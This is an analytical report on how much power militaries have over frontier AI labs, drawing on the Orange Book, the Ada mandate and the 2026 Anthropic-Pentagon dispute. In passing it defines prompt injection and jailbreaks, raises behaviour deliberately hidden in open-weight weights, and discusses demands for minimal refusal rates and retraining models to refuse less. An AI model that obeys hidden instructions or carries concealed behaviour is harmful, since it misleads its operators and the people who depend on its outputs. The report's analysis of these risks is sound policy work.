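The Orange Book used the shared language of a small research community, and junior evaluators had to apply it to products nobody had foreseen. When they asked its writers what a term meant, the writers often disagreed.

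The Center therefore began treating each ruling as case law. A ruling could take from weeks to years, and until it came a vendor might not know how to design the next part of its system. The rulings usually added requirements, which became known as "criteria creep". A 1988 entry on an online forum shared by vendors and evaluators defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding extensive design documents even for C2 products. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which the developers didn't use.

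### The defenders' reply

The programme failed to produce the rich supply of high-security systems it was meant to, but its defenders point to progress at the lower levels of security. Individual logins, access controls and audit logs are now normal in commercial operating systems. Faigin, in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post for the book's thirtieth anniversary, argues that "C2 by '92" was one reason Microsoft built stronger security into Windows NT, the basis of today's Windows. A veteran of the evaluations replied that they had yielded only a tiny number of products, most of them in configurations too limited for real use. The veteran also called the Orange Book a tremendous success in another way, because the NSA's teams, and engineers who later changed jobs, spread knowledge of security through the industry.

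Lipner accepts that C2 features are common but calls it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. This doubt is well founded, since vendors developed RACF and two competing products in the 1970s and early 1980s, mostly before the Orange Book existed, because more people were sharing each mainframe. However, the 1991 study reports that many people at the time believed the 1987 policy had stimulated production of C2 systems. The policy probably did bring these features forward and make them more uniform, but computers would very likely have gained them anyway as networks spread.

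The assurance half of the programme had less lasting effect. In the late 1990s independent researchers began demonstrating flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. In 2014 the body running the American successor to the Center's scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify the cost. Schaefer instead blames the retreat from the Orange Book, arguing that its successors let everyone write their own requirements and that the industry went on to sell bloated systems that wouldn't even deserve a C2 rating.

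### Ada

The Pentagon also tried to standardise the programming language used for its software. In the 1970s its programmers used an estimated 450 languages and dialects, and often only the original contractor could maintain a system. From 1968 to 1973 the total cost of the Pentagon's computer systems rose by 51% while hardware became much cheaper. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997) recounts that defence officials found no existing language good enough for embedded software, the kind that runs inside weapons and aircraft. They sponsored a new one, Ada, which came out in 1980.

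Ada was also meant to make software safer. A programmer can declare feet and metres as different types of number, and the compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, will then reject code that adds one to the other. If a program tries to store an eleventh item in a list with room for ten, Ada normally raises an error, whereas the older language C may overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which in a missile or an aircraft could be the altitude.

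The review committee concluded that Ada gave the Pentagon better combat software at a lower lifetime cost. The National Research Council admitted that the data were too patchy to settle the question on their own, so the committee also relied on anecdotes and expert judgement. Two firms that sold Ada products had representatives on the committee. Its conclusion is plausible for weapons software, but the evidence was thinner than one would expect for a rule covering most of the Pentagon's software.

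In 1983 the Pentagon required Ada for new mission-critical systems, and in 1987 it extended the requirement to most of the software it bought or wrote. A project that wanted to use another language needed a waiver from a very senior official. The services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992: 14 in the Navy, 14 in the Air Force and three in the Army.

That is weak evidence of compliance, because in 1994 Ada accounted for only 33% of the mission-critical code written in conventional high-level languages. Another 22% was in C, which had never been on the Pentagon's approved list. Some of this code may have been older than the mandate, but the committee also heard testimony that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver rule. Other managers used Ada where it made little economic sense because they feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them.

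If every project had followed the process, the officials in charge wouldn't have had the expertise to assess all the requests. Neither Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary responsible, nor any other Pentagon official had cracked down on the projects that skipped it, according to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996).

Ada hardly caught on outside defence. The first compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive. New processors usually got a C compiler first, and an Ada compiler often came last. Only six of the 53 leading American computer science programmes taught the language. The job market also gave programmers good reason to learn other languages. In job advertisements from two large newspapers, the committee found that Ada accounted for less than 3% of the mentions of programming languages and tools, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23%.

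This hurt the Pentagon as well. Commercial databases and window systems usually came with an interface for C programs. The Ada interface could arrive months or years later and often cost more. Perry's 1994 memo had pushed the services towards commercial products, and the Ada rule made those products harder to use.

The committee recommended keeping the requirement for combat software and dropping it for everything else. It also told the Pentagon to spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and support, or abandon the requirement. The Pentagon was then planning to cut a $10 million annual budget to almost nothing, although it had nearly 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons and command systems.

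In April 1997 the Pentagon dropped the requirement for combat software too. Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, ended the waivers and asked only that projects consider Ada among other languages. Jerry Rudisin of Rational Software, a leading seller of Ada compilers and tools, told Keller, a trade reporter, that many engineers disliked Ada because the Pentagon had forced it on them, and that the change might reduce their hostility.

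### When a minority buyer's requirement spreads

The two cases suggest four conditions that help a requirement spread from a minority buyer to products in general: other customers want it, it costs little, someone can check it quickly, and the buyer actually refuses products without it. The cases can't prove this list, since it comes from them, but they do indicate which conditions matter most.

| Condition | C2 features | Classes B2 to A1 | Ada |
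|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers want it | Yes | No | Only in a few industries |
| It costs little | Mostly | No | No |
| Someone can check it quickly | The features, but not the rating | No | Yes |
| The buyer refuses products without it | More often after 1987 | Rarely | Rarely |
| Did it spread? | Yes | No | No |

Demand from other customers is the explanation that best fits how the two standards fared. Even Ada found civilian users in commercial aviation, process control and medical instruments, where a software fault can also kill people. Militaries will have some requirements for frontier models that other customers share and some that they don't. A bank wants a model that ignores instructions hidden in a document about as much as an army does, but it has no use for one that sorts paragraphs by security classification.

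A standard's burden matters partly because suppliers have to decide whether to put a feature in their main products. IBM's engineers thought that clearing old data from new files would slow RACF too much, but a competitor, ACF2, included the feature and received a C2 rating. Reaching B2 or B3 could require a company to restructure its operating system. The government also reviewed every export of a system rated B3 or above. According to the National Academies, it had approved all of the roughly 15 applications a year, but the delay and uncertainty still deterred vendors. Many of them earned half or more of their revenue abroad and wouldn't expose a mainstream product to that process. Ada's costs fell mainly on users, who had to pay for compilers and training.

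Quick checking is not enough to make a standard succeed. The Ada mandate failed even though anyone could open a file and see whether the code was in Ada. The C2 features spread even though official ratings took years, because an administrator could see at once whether a system had logins and an audit log. It is much harder to tell whether those features will withstand an attacker. Slow checks therefore do the most damage when the requirement is for assurance, and the problem is worse for AI models that labs replace within months.

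The Pentagon seldom refused products. The 1991 study examined 30 recent government requests for bids, ten of them from defence organisations. Only five of those ten cited the official security standards, and only two named an Orange Book class. Agencies that were supposed to require rated products tended to buy whatever was available and compatible with what they already had, so vendors lost few sales by skipping evaluation. The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems* (1988) let officials substitute physical or administrative safeguards where new security features would cost too much or take too long. It also accepted unlisted products for systems that needed more than C2. Schaefer could rarely persuade even the Center's own managers to use products from its list.

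These failures were partly due to a lack of suppliers. The Air Force once dropped a C2 security requirement for personal computers because no conforming machine existed. When it tried to require a B2 operating system, only Multics qualified, and a procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive. A buyer who insists on something new may have no suppliers at first and then only one, and procurement rules make both situations awkward.

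The NSA avoided this problem with a secure telephone, the STU-III. It had five vendors compete on the design, and three went on to make products. A commercial product came out less than three years after the contract awards, and the price of a secure unit fell from over $10,000 to about $2,000. In 1990 the Pentagon bought several thousand of the phones and set most aside to lend to defence contractors, because a secure call needs a secure phone at both ends. The government got what it wanted by paying for a separate product and supplying many of the users itself, but this didn't make ordinary telephones secure.

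## What gives a military buyer power over an AI supplier

Buyer power is a customer's ability to change what a supplier makes or the terms on which it sells. It is greatest in a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Only the US Navy buys American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, so a shipyard that dislikes the Navy's welding standards cannot sell a carrier to anyone else. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argued in the mid-2010s that Pentagon purchasing had evolved around a "traditional monopsony" and no longer suited the technology market. By its figures, the US government's share of the world's research and development spending had fallen from over half in the mid-1980s to about a tenth. Technology companies could turn down military work, and some did. Schaft, a Japanese robotics start-up, placed first in a Pentagon contest in 2013, but Google bought the company and kept it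 out of further defence work.

In a market with many buyers, power depends more on each side's outside option, meaning what it gets without a deal. Suppose the intelligence unit wants its summariser to cite a source for every sentence. If another lab sells a model that is almost as good, the unit can credibly threaten to leave. But if its current supplier can quickly sell the same computing capacity to a bank, the threat won't worry the supplier much.

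A switching cost is whatever a customer has to spend or give up to change suppliers. It makes the buyer's outside option worse. For example, analysts who have spent a year learning which of a model's summaries to distrust would have to start again with a new model.

A related problem is hold-up, in which one side invests in something useful only within the relationship and the other side then demands better terms. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes how the Pentagon came to fear this in early 2026. After the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the under secretary, saw a threat to the Pentagon's access and realised that the Pentagon depended on one supplier "without another alternative".

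A sudden cut-off was less likely than Michael feared, because Anthropic has no "kill switch" for deployed models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found the lack of a kill switch undisputed. But Anthropic could have withheld its next model, a serious threat when the leading model changes every few months.

A customer can also demand new terms after a supplier has invested in serving it. Anthropic had undergone 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance and had built Claude Gov when the Pentagon told it in autumn 2025 to remove all its usage restrictions. The clearance and a model built for intelligence work are worth little to other customers. Labs that expect such treatment will invest less in military products. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warned that technology companies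 would "rationally recalculate" whether government sales were worth the risk. The brief advocates for companies that sell to the government, but this argument follows ordinary business logic.

### The argument that militaries cannot impose requirements

The argument that militaries have little power over AI labs has two premises. The first is that militaries account for a small share of the labs' sales, so a lab would lose little revenue without them. The second is that militaries have no adequate substitute for a frontier model. A lab can therefore refuse any requirement it dislikes, and the military has to take the product as it is or go without.

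The first premise is true of direct sales. Anthropic's July 2025 contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's revenue as $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The contract's maximum value was about 14% of a quarter's revenue when it was new and about 1.2% a year later.

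Even these percentages overstate the Pentagon's importance as a customer, because they compare two years of possible spending with three months of sales. Comparing yearly amounts is fairer, and at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would sell $68 billion in a year.

| Source of revenue | Amount per year | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The July 2025 contract, if the Pentagon spent up to the ceiling | $100 million | 0.15% |
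| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million | over 0.2% |
| Expected sales to the whole public sector | over $500 million | over 0.7% |

The last two amounts come from a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, as summarised in Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. Ramasamy was describing what Anthropic stood to lose, so he had no reason to make the amounts look small. They mattered more when he filed the declaration in March 2026, as $500 million would have been more than 5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which was about $9 billion.

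OpenAI depends on the Pentagon just as little. The consultancy TBR's analysis *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* puts the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's Pentagon contract at 0.8% of the company's rumoured annual revenue in early 2026.

The Pentagon's AI budget is far larger than these contracts, but most of it goes elsewhere. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. The entire request is less than Anthropic now earns in a quarter. Diverting a tenth of it to Anthropic would add about 2% to the company's current sales. Any lab would take that increase seriously, but not enough to redesign its main product without considering what its other customers wanted.

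### What defence work is worth beyond the contract

Defence contractors buy AI models too, and they care what the Pentagon thinks of the supplier. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out on security grounds. In a declaration quoted in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue would be at risk if customers stopped using Claude only in their work for the Pentagon. If they became wary of dealing with Anthropic at all, he estimated, the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar firms, and several billion dollars overall.

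Those figures overstate the Pentagon's power as a customer. If the Pentagon stopped buying, the supplier would lose only the Pentagon's own spending. The larger losses in Rao's estimate come from the government's legal power to frighten other customers away.

The dispute did scare some customers. According to Republic World, a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract with Anthropic, and talks worth about $180 million with banks and other financial institutions ran into trouble. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

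Yet Anthropic's business did very well in the months after the designation. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reported that annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion by April 2026, mostly because of business customers. The dispute also won it some consumers. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, ChatGPT uninstalls jumped 295% in a day, and Claude downloads rose 51% over the weekend. A one-day jump is weak evidence about lasting revenue, but it does suggest that a lab can lose civilian customers by agreeing to a military's terms as well as by refusing them. A lab can also lose staff, as OpenAI did when a senior robotics engineer resigned over the deal.

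The Pentagon can also offer suppliers benefits other than money. TBR thinks that becoming the default replacement for Claude was worth much more to OpenAI than the contract, because other defence buyers would follow. The U.S. Naval Institute article proposed that the military evaluate commercial products and give the good ones a "seal of approval" that companies could use in their marketing. A bank might well pay more for a model that had passed a demanding military security test. A small customer could gain influence this way at little expense, provided the results came out before the lab replaced the model.

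### A worked example

Whether a lab accepts a requirement depends on what the requirement costs it and what the contract pays. The example below is hypothetical except for the $68 billion in annual sales, which is Anthropic's recent annualized rate.

A military offers an AI lab a contract that would bring in $50 million a year in margin (revenue minus the cost of serving the customer). In return, it wants the model to attach a confidence rating to every factual statement. The lab could train and maintain a separate military version for $20 million a year. It would still gain $30 million a year, so it agrees.

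Now suppose the military insists that the lab change its main model. Some civilian customers leave because the ratings irritate them, and the lab loses 0.3% of its sales, or $204 million. If its margin on those sales is 50%, it loses $102 million to gain $50 million, so it refuses.

The lab will comply if the cheapest way to do so costs less than $50 million. Since a separate version would cost $20 million, the lab will change its main model only if that costs less. At a 50% margin, that means losing less than $40 million in sales, or about 0.06% of the total. Losing forty customers who each spend $1 million a year would be enough to rule out that change, and Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers of at least that size by April 2026.

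Anthropic would have decided differently when it was smaller. In the third quarter of 2025, its annualized sales were $5.6 billion.

| | At 2025 sales | At 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $5.6 billion | $68 billion |
| Margin lost by changing the main model | $8.4 million | $102 million |
| Cost of a separate version | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cheapest way to comply | Change the main model | Build a separate version |

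Under the same contract and requirement, the smaller lab would have given confidence ratings to all its users. As labs grow, they tend to put military requirements into military versions, so civilian users stop seeing the effects. This protects civilians from changes they wouldn't want, such as a model that answers more questions about weapons. It also means a military can pay for a safety improvement that never reaches anyone else.

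If civilian customers also want a feature that the military asks for, the lab loses no sales by adding it and would put it in the main model. Computer makers did this with the logins and audit logs required by the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's computer security standard.

A lab can't meet some military requirements by adapting a separate version of its existing model. If the military wanted certain material excluded from pretraining, the lab would have to repeat pretraining, which costs far more than $20 million, so it would refuse.

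The 50% margin is an assumption, but the separate version stays cheaper at any margin above about 10%. Nolan reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for Anthropic, but that is too low to use here because it also subtracts research and other costs that the lab would still pay after losing a customer.

A bigger weakness of the example is that its lab cares only about this year's profit. Ramasamy expected public-sector business to grow to several billion dollars a year within five years, and a lab might accept a loss now to keep its place in that market. Labs also turn down money. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against a stated public benefit, so it can refuse a profitable requirement or meet an unprofitable one. In the 2025 talks it agreed to drop most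 of its usage restrictions but kept two, at the risk of losing every Pentagon contract.

### Rival labs

The second premise, that militaries lack substitutes, proved false within a day. Hours after the government cut off Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI signed "the deal that Anthropic wouldn't", according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". Michael told a podcast that he wanted all the labs on "the same exact terms", for redundancy. By May he had promised never again to rely on a single AI supplier, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026).

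Switching still took months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon needed more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows (Fortune, 2026). By September the figure was about 90%.

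People disagree about how disruptive the move was. Michael told a defence conference that the workflows were "very similar" and the disruption "minimal", according to Breaking Defense (2026). Scientific American expected the heaviest users to suffer most, because they had built their own workflows around Claude and learned where it went wrong. The trade associations argued in their brief that contractors had used Claude to write code that they could no longer separate from the rest of their products. Michael was defending his own decision, and the number of workflows moved doesn't measure how well the new ones work. But he was right that the Pentagon could switch, although the difficulty of switching delayed the move by half a year.

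The Pentagon may have lost some capability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that some officials privately believed Anthropic was a big reason the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China in using AI for defence. Michael himself called Claude particularly good at coding. The loss would shrink as other labs caught up, or grow if Anthropic pulled ahead.

Competition between labs helps a military most when it wants a restriction removed. Any lab can agree to that by signing a contract, so the military needs only one willing lab, and the others then have to decide whether to match it. Competition helps less when the military wants something that takes engineering work. If no lab offers a summariser with reliable confidence ratings, threatening to switch labs won't produce one, just as the Air Force couldn't buy secure personal computers when nobody made them.

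Spreading the work around can even make such requirements harder to impose. In the worked example, the $50 million in margin covered the $20 million cost of a military version. If the military splits the same spending equally among four labs, each earns only $12.5 million in margin, so none can profitably build one. The Pentagon would have backup suppliers but no custom version. It could avoid this by holding a competition and giving most of the work to the winner, but then it would be relying on one lab again.

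### Open-weight models

A military that downloads an open-weight model gets more control over it than any lab is likely to grant by contract. It can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests, run it on a submarine with no outside connection, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. The supplier can't withdraw the model or see what the military does with it.

In 2024 researchers linked to China's military, the People's Liberation Army, described an intelligence tool called ChatBIT that they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them.

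A buyer that chooses an open-weight model usually gives up some months of progress, because the best open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones. How much that matters depends on the job. An older model may summarise reports well, but a team using one to look for flaws in an enemy's software might be badly outmatched. Bego suggests that a fall in AI valuations could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper, open-source ones that are good enough for most uses. That would help militaries with small budgets most.

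A military that uses an open-weight model takes over work that the lab would otherwise do. It needs chips to run the model, engineers to adapt it, and testers to find out what the adaptation broke. It still has no say in the original training. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American or European force that used one for secret work would have to rule out behaviour deliberately hidden in the weights, which nobody can yet do reliably. Western forces do have alternatives, since OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, but labs have little reason to release their best models this way.

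### Training by the state

A government could train its own frontier model and regain the control a buyer has when it commissions a system. Money is the smallest obstacle, at least for the United States. According to The Times of India, Anthropic had spent over $10 billion on training and running its models by March 2026, and had raised more than $60 billion from investors. Ten billion dollars is about 1% of annual US defence spending. But the government would have to keep paying, since a model that matched the labs' best in January could be well behind by December.

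Chips would be harder to get. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and Nolan reports that the computing it buys at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than what it gets under long contracts. A government that started buying late would have to pay those higher prices or use its legal powers to get chips ahead of the companies it also buys from.

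Hiring researchers might be the hardest part of building frontier AI for a military. Most US civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers make many times that. A contractor could pay more, but would still have to persuade researchers to leave a lab for a project with fewer chips and less freedom to publish.

A military model would also have far fewer users to find its faults before soldiers did. Even before frontier models existed, the U.S. Naval Institute article described trying to develop superior technology in every military field as "brute force" and impractical. Militaries do, however, routinely train small models for single tasks, such as spotting vehicles in satellite images.

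eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said after the break with Anthropic that the department was bringing several language models into "government-owned environments". The models will run in those environments, but the labs will still train them.

### National suppliers

Most of the world's militaries would be foreign customers of an American lab, and the US government could cut them off. In June 2026 it imposed an export control that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. Bego describes governments turning to domestic suppliers for similar reasons, even when the products cost more or are less mature. China, France and Britain have taken different approaches to this.

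China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to give the armed forces access to technology from civilian companies and universities. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) still buys much of its AI through published tenders, some of which private companies win. But it bargains from a much stronger legal position than the Pentagon. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese lab publicly refusing the PLA and then suing the government, as Anthropic did in the United States. The PLA can also use open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek without negotiating with them.

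China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a great deal of control over access and terms. It has less over design, because Chinese labs also depend on civilian customers, and ordering a lab to be more reliable doesn't give its engineers a way to do it. The PLA also gives up some capability because US export controls restrict the supply of the most advanced chips. Foreign companies may stop dealing with labs that supply the PLA. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had designated as Chinese military companies. A Chinese lab with customers abroad therefore has its own reasons to limit its dealings with the PLA, even if it can't say so.

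France can buy from a domestic lab. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that releases many of its models with open weights. The agreement covers the armed forces and several public research bodies, and the models run on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry's AI agency, which has its own engineers and a classified supercomputer, oversees the work.

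France gets control of the data, the hosting and the timing of updates, and a supplier that Washington can't simply order to stop. It probably also gets more influence over the product. Mistral's sales are a small fraction of Anthropic's, so a contract of the same size matters much more to Mistral, as it does to the smaller lab in the worked example. In return, French forces use models that have generally trailed the best American ones. France's independence is also incomplete, because both Mistral and the ministry rely on American chips.

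Britain has kept access to the best models but accepted more dependence on American suppliers. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and no independent British lab trains frontier models. The Ministry of Defence has mostly bought from American firms, and in 2025 it signed a £400 million contract with Google for a secure cloud. Such contracts can specify where British data is stored and who may read it, but they give the ministry little say over how a lab trains its models and none over US export restrictions.

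The British government has gained some influence over AI labs by testing their models. Researchers at its AI Security Institute do this under voluntary agreements, often before the models are released. The labs cooperate partly because the researchers find flaws the labs have missed. The institute doesn't need to be a large customer to be useful to them, and it spends very little compared with what they earn. But it can't force a lab to fix a flaw or delay a release, and a lab that found the testing too intrusive could end it.

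## What counts as a safety requirement, and how it is tested

A safety requirement is a condition on a model's behaviour, testing, security or use that one party makes binding on the other. Britain's AI Security Institute reports flaws to labs, but its reports aren't requirements because labs are free to ignore them. There are four kinds of requirement, which people often confuse when they argue about control of military AI.

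| Kind | Example for the intelligence unit's summariser | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Every sentence cites the report it came from | The military |
| Evidence | The lab supplies test results with each new version | The military |
| Security and availability | Nobody can steal or alter the weights, and the lab can't withdraw the model in a crisis | The military |
| Use | Analysts may not use the model to watch Americans in bulk | In recent disputes, the supplier |

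The military and the law also decide how most weapons are used. A missile manufacturer doesn't tell the Air Force which targets it may strike. The labs departed from this by attaching usage policies to their models. The Pentagon objected and gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February 2026, which *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers. It also blacklisted the company, and an appeals court upheld that decision in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

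These kinds of requirement overlap in practice. A lab can write a limit on use into the contract, or train the model to refuse, which makes the limit part of the model's behaviour. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", a behaviour that would have weakened any limits on use that OpenAI had trained into the model.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The most detailed American test rules are for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers both weapons that select and engage targets on their own once an operator has activated them and weapons that engage only the targets an operator has picked. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

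Testers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first round of operational testing, any change to the system needs further tests to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. If engineers change an approved weapon's algorithms so much that the old approval no longer fits, the officials have to review it again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

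The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while ensuring the weapon can still carry out its mission, but it doesn't give an acceptable failure rate. The under secretary for research is responsible for setting minimum reliability thresholds, and CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, is responsible for guidance on how to test a weapon's AI components. The standard for passing therefore depends on that guidance and on each weapon's own requirements.

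The directive also leaves out most of what militaries do with frontier models. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and every system that isn't a weapon. It doesn't cover the summariser or, apparently, a model that suggests targets to a planner, as long as that model isn't part of a weapon system. None of the main military uses of Claude that Amodei listed would normally come under the directive.

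### What Congress has required

Congress has started to write rules for the AI that the directive doesn't cover. They are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy bill, which became law on 18 December 2025.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) orders the Pentagon to set up a team, led by the head of CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures, security rules, documentation of how a model was developed, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must finish it by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

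A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or the department's other work, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil would almost certainly qualify. A summariser that serves sixty analysts would not, no matter how much harm a wrong summary could do. The analysts' unit might still come under other rules, because the same act requires the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, according to Lawfare, a legal publication.

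Two other provisions deal with security. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a policy against attacks specific to AI. These attacks include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and jailbreaks, in which a user words a request to get around the model's limits. They also include tampering with the model and extracting a copy of it. The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

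In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress told the Pentagon to impose security requirements on the companies, covering weights, source code, training data and the software that tests a model's trustworthiness. For the most capable systems, the strictest level must give protection similar to that of national security computer systems. This could affect a lab's main business, because a military variant shares most of its development with the commercial model, and a lab can't easily protect one set of weights while leaving a nearly identical set exposed.

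But Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh these benefits against the downside of slowing AI development. It required a progress report on the security framework after 180 days but set no date for finishing the framework. Its clearest ban concerned the supplier's nationality. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, among the act's provisions.

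*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the fiscal 2027 act, then still a bill, on 8 December 2026. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a section on an alternative testing route for some weapons programmes, and a pilot of automated tools for securing the data in AI systems. Members had proposed more direct rules earlier in the year. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Such a provision would limit use by law, giving a supplier less reason to insist on its own limit.

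### Hegseth's memo of January 2026

Three weeks after the fiscal 2026 act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior commanders and officials a six-page AI strategy memo dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Its aim was to make the armed forces "AI-first". It started seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One was to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, was to give three million personnel access to leading models.

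Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July 2026). This language lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's usage policy prohibits. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". (Defense One (2026) reported that the order went to the under secretary for research, but the memo names the under secretary for acquisition.)

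The deadline for new models was shorter. CDAO had to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready for military use within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion", so a lab that wants more time to test a military version could lose work to one that doesn't.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". There is good reason to think he meant AI alignment, but the memo doesn't define the word, and elsewhere it uses "aligned" to mean agreeing with a policy. He may have meant that projects should go ahead before every office agrees. Either way, CDAO had to measure how fast projects deployed AI and, separately, how much people used it and how it affected missions. None of these directly measures how often a system fails.

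In the memo, Hegseth also called for removing "blockers" in data sharing, security authorisation, testing and certification, contracting and hiring, and in "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He gave a new Barrier Removal Board, under Emil Michael's research office, the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. As worded, that power could extend to Directive 3000.09, which is a departmental policy, although the memo doesn't mention it. The board can't waive requirements that Congress wrote into the NDAA.

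There is a reasonable case for deploying new models quickly. Hegseth pointed out that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and an analyst who must use a nine-month-old model while testers finish their work may get more errors than the new one would make. A long test can therefore lead to deaths too. But a model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular job, such as reading a dialect, and only a test of that job will show it. The memo sets a deadline for delivering the model but none for running such tests.

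The memo also puts CDAO in an awkward position. Congress made the office responsible for writing the framework for assessing models, and Hegseth told it to behave as a "Wartime CDAO" and get models into use quickly. It can do both if it automates its tests well. If it can't, it will meet the 30-day target every month, but at best it will meet the assessment deadline in 2028.

Hegseth set one requirement for how models behave. He wanted benchmarks for "objectivity" within 90 days, because he believed that ideological tuning stops models from giving truthful answers. Truthfulness is a sensible requirement for a summariser, but the benchmark would be more useful to the unit if it covered misread reports and invented troop movements as well as political slant.

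### A civilian agency's attempt at the same clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that federal agencies use to buy commercial products. In March 2026 it proposed a clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which shows how much a government buyer might ask for when it writes the terms itself.

The draft gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the AI from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies, but said this didn't require anyone to retrain the model or change its weights. That exception was large because most refusals come from post-training. A supplier could have switched off its classifiers and rewritten its standing instructions, and the model would still have refused much as before.

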